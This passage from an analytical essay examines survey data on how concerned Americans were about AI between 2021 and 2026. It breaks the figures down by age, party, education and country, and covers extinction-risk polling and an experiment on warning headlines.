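The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement all fell between those two polls, but so did the release of GPT-4 and many people's first conversations with a chatbot. The timing can't show how much of the rise the warnings caused.

Only the concerned answer grew over those eight months. The middle answer fell ten points, which could be a sign of polarization, but the excited answer also fell five. If the three answers are scored −1, 0 and 1, the variance among people who answered fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.45, and was 0.43 by June 2026. Two equal camps at opposite ends would have a variance of 1. The most common answer moved from the middle of the scale to the concerned end, and no second peak appeared at the excited end.

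Concern then stopped rising, although AI kept improving. An information cascade based on very little evidence should have been easy to reverse, but three years of news did not reverse the rise in concern. However, much of that news was about more capable systems, which gave worried people little reason to relax. The poll question also cannot detect growing alarm among people who had already chosen "more concerned".

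Attention to AI kept growing after concern had levelled off. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 47 per cent in 2025. Fourteen points of that increase came after August 2023, when concern was flat, so hearing more about AI did not by itself make the country more worried.

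Exposure doesn't neatly explain the 2023 jump either. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, the share who were mainly concerned rose by 16 points, from 31 to 47 per cent. Among those who had heard only a little, it rose by 19 points, to 58 per cent. If the warnings had caused the whole rise, one might expect the people who followed the news most closely to have moved most, although they may also have had firmer opinions to begin with. The growth in awareness can't account for the rise arithmetically, because people who had heard a lot were less worried than the rest. Moving another 7 per cent of adults into that group would have lowered overall concern by about half a point.

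### Which groups moved

Age is the only characteristic with published figures from all six polls. The table shows the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI, and the gap between the oldest and youngest groups in percentage points. The figures are from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Oldest minus youngest |
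|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 12 |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 16 |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 19 |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 20 |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 9 |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 4 |

Between December 2022 and August 2023, concern about AI rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. It also rose by similar amounts in both parties between 2021 and 2023. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that 45 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats were mainly concerned in 2021. Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* gives the 2023 figures as 59 and 46 per cent.

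| | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans minus Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| July–August 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | −1 |

The movement up to 2023 looks even more uniform when measured in odds. The odds that a person was mainly concerned grew by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9 in all four age groups and in both parties. This is roughly what we would expect if worry lay on a continuous scale, everyone above a certain point answered "more concerned", and each group had moved up the scale by about the same distance.

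If people had been copying one another as a single herd, the less worried groups should also have moved closer to the more worried ones. In 2023 the party gap had narrowed only from 14 points to 13, and the age gap had grown from 16 points to 19. Groups would move in parallel like this if they started with different views and responded to the same news. Herding among reporters and public figures may still have influenced the news, but a poll of their audience would not show that.

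The age groups later converged, for reasons that probably had little to do with the events of 2023. Concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell by 12. Young adults had become much more pessimistic about work. The share of them who expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 64 to 71 per cent.

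The difference between people with and without a university degree hardly changed. In 2021, 32 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of other adults were mainly concerned. By 2025 both figures had risen by about 13 points. Kennedy and colleagues' appendix gives the full 2025 distribution for the main groups.

| June 2025 | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
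| Men | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Women | 55% | 36% | 8% |
| Aged 18–29 | 47% | 39% | 14% |
| Aged 30–49 | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Aged 50–64 | 52% | 40% | 7% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 39% | 4% |
| Postgraduate degree | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| University degree | 46% | 39% | 14% |
| Some university | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| Secondary school or less | 54% | 36% | 9% |
| Republicans | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Democrats | 51% | 39% | 10% |

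Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by at least three to one in every row. The gap between men and women was ten times the gap between the parties. According to *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026), women now use chatbots about as widely as men do but are still more sceptical of what AI will do to their lives.

About 3 per cent of the people Pew's recruiters originally approached end up answering a poll like the one in 2025, which is a reason for caution about the exact levels. The low response rate matters less for the trend, since it was also only 4 per cent in December 2022.

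### What the concern was about

Someone who is more concerned than excited about AI in daily life may never have thought about human extinction. In the 2025 poll, 57 per cent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. When Kennedy and colleagues asked this group for their main reason, the most common answer was that AI would erode human skills and relationships (27 per cent). Another 18 per cent mentioned false information, and 17 per cent doubted that people could control AI.

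So just under one adult in ten both rated the risks as high and gave control as a reason. Even that group is broader than the people who fear extinction, because it includes a man who complained that society would be too slow to regulate. Open answers are incomplete, but these are a reason not to assume that the 52 per cent had come to share Hinton's view.

When pollsters asked directly about threats to humanity, many people said they saw one. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 4,415 American adults online between 9 and 15 May 2023, in a poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in support of its statement. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reported that 61 per cent believed AI could threaten civilization. Another 22 per cent disagreed and 17 per cent were unsure, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*. About 70 per cent of Donald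 Trump's 2020 voters saw a threat, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's. That gap is close to the 13-point difference between the parties in general concern about AI that summer.

A threat to civilization is vaguer than extinction. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Neither this poll nor the one about civilization had an earlier version with the same wording, so they cannot establish whether the fear was new.

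Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled the public on both of the documents at the centre of the dispute. In its April 2023 poll of 2,444 adults, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 51 per cent supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. YouGov, which worded the question differently, had found 58 to 61 per cent in favour. The change in wording therefore shifted support by seven to ten points, which would be a substantial change in opinion if it had happened from one year to the next.

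On 2 and 3 June, days after the extinction statement was released, Rethink Priorities showed it to another 2,407 adults. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023) reports that 59 per cent agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15 per cent, three times the usual median among AI researchers. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, but a long tail of high answers raised the mean to 26 per cent.

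Yet about two-thirds of the same people said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects. The share was similar in April, so the extinction statement doesn't seem to have made people dwell on the danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15 per cent but hardly ever thinks about it probably doesn't hold that belief very firmly, so a headline or a trusted politician should be able to change it easily.

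### Do warnings change people's minds?

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning, which polls taken months apart cannot. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a cause of harm to society today, or as a benefit, then asked about their worries. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it.

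This makes it plausible that the coverage of 2023 had some effect on what the public believed. The results also counter the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms, at least for individual readers. People who read about catastrophe were no less worried about immediate harms, and participants were far more concerned about those harms than about existential ones. The results don't show whether the warnings divert newspaper coverage or ministers' time from present harms.

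Asking people about their worries shortly after they read a headline can't show how long the effect lasts. Outside an experiment, people also encounter rebuttals from people like LeCun, and they may see similar headlines every week. Comparing kinds of headline also doesn't show whom people believe. To test whether people defer to scientists or party leaders, an experimenter would need to attribute the same warning to different people, such as a prize-winning researcher, a Republican senator and a Democratic one, and compare the results.

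The public wasn't copying the average expert. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that in 2024, 47 per cent of AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11 per cent of the public. Experts were also more than three times as likely to expect AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years. If Americans were following experts, they must have been following the worried ones, whom they were more likely to have seen on the news. But people can worry about losing their jobs to AI without following any expert, and could easily disagree with those who build AI for a living.

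### The parties change places

National concern about AI held steady after 2023, but between 2023 and 2025 it fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) found that the two parties were equally concerned for the first time since pollsters began asking the question.

Both changes are larger than the margin of error for one party, roughly three points. Some of the Republican fall may have come from people switching parties rather than changing their views, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if newcomers had made up a tenth of Republicans in 2025 and none of them had been mainly concerned, the party's figure would have fallen only from 59 to about 53 per cent.

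Each party kept moving after their views converged, at least on related questions, so the convergence may not have been herding toward a shared view. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by a February 2026 survey, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. In September, Pew reported that Democrats had also become more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs. The same month, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

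The 24-point gap is larger than any in the Pew series and in the opposite direction. The sizes are not directly comparable, because "very serious" is a more demanding answer than "more concerned than excited". YouGov also ran its poll about ten days after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage. But the change of direction appears in questions about regulation, jobs and risk, so it is unlikely to result from one pollster's wording.

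Group polarization is a poor explanation for the reversal. Republicans were more inclined to worry than Democrats in 2023, so talking among themselves should have made them worry more. Instead they became less worried, and Democrats became more worried. Some other influence must have been stronger than the parties' existing leanings.

The most likely explanation for the partisan split is the change of government in January 2025. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, noted that the new administration favoured AI development and deregulation. In that poll, Republicans and Democrats held roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024. By 2026, Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable.

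Views on regulators follow a similar pattern. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats' greater trust in a foreign regulator is easier to explain by who was in charge in Washington than by the technology itself.

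Party supporters may have taken their view of AI from their leaders, in which case the partisan split would resemble herding within each party. Differences in trust could produce the same split without any copying, because a Democrat who distrusts the president has a reason to worry about a technology he promotes. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the split came well after the warnings of 2023 and had a different cause from the quarrel among researchers.

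### How partisan AI became by late 2026

The parties still broadly agreed after the reversal. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that 64 per cent of Americans held that view by October 2026 and that worries about AI crossed party lines. In an NBC News poll seven months earlier, 57 per cent of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 34 per cent thought the opposite (Smith, *Poll*, 2026). Of the subjects in that poll, only Iran and the Democratic Party were less popular than AI.

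This is compatible with YouGov's 24-point gap if the parties differ mainly in how strongly they feel. Suppose 80 per cent of each party think the risks are serious, with Democrats split 53 per cent "very" to 27 per cent "somewhat" and Republicans split 29 to 51. A pollster who combined the two answers could report that the parties agree, while one who counted only "very" could report a 24-point gap.

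Party is still a poor guide to what an individual thinks, because most of the disagreement was between people who vote the same way. When Republicans were 13 points more concerned than Democrats in 2023, party accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in their answers. For the 24-point gap in September 2026, it accounted for about 6 per cent. Opinion may well have become more divided by party, but two polls with different wording can't establish that.

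Disagreement inside the Republican Party was probably growing. A clear majority of its supporters were mainly concerned about AI in 2023, but by 2025 they were evenly split. Among its politicians, a populist wing was increasingly at odds with allies of the technology industry over regulation, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited the states' power to regulate AI. The share of Democrats who were mainly concerned changed less, from 46 per cent to 51, so they were about evenly split in both years.

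Neither party had a clear position on AI for voters to adopt, and voters in the NBC poll did not think either party was handling AI policy well. A party's supporters are unlikely to unite on an issue while its leaders still disagree about it.

### Other countries

In 2025 Pew asked its question about concern and excitement over AI in 25 countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in the median country 34 per cent were more concerned, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited. Those figures are closer to American opinion in 2022 than in 2025. Americans were among the most worried, along with people in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half were mainly concerned. Equal concern and excitement was the most common answer in 15 of the countries.

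One set of results from 2025 can't show whether other countries had a jump like the American one in 2023. Differences in levels between countries could come from separate cascades, as Kuran and Sunstein suggested for French and American views of nuclear power, but they could also come from differences in the countries' economies and in how much people trust their governments. Pessimism about work, at least, is widespread. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found the same worry about jobs across 37 countries that had been rising among Americans.
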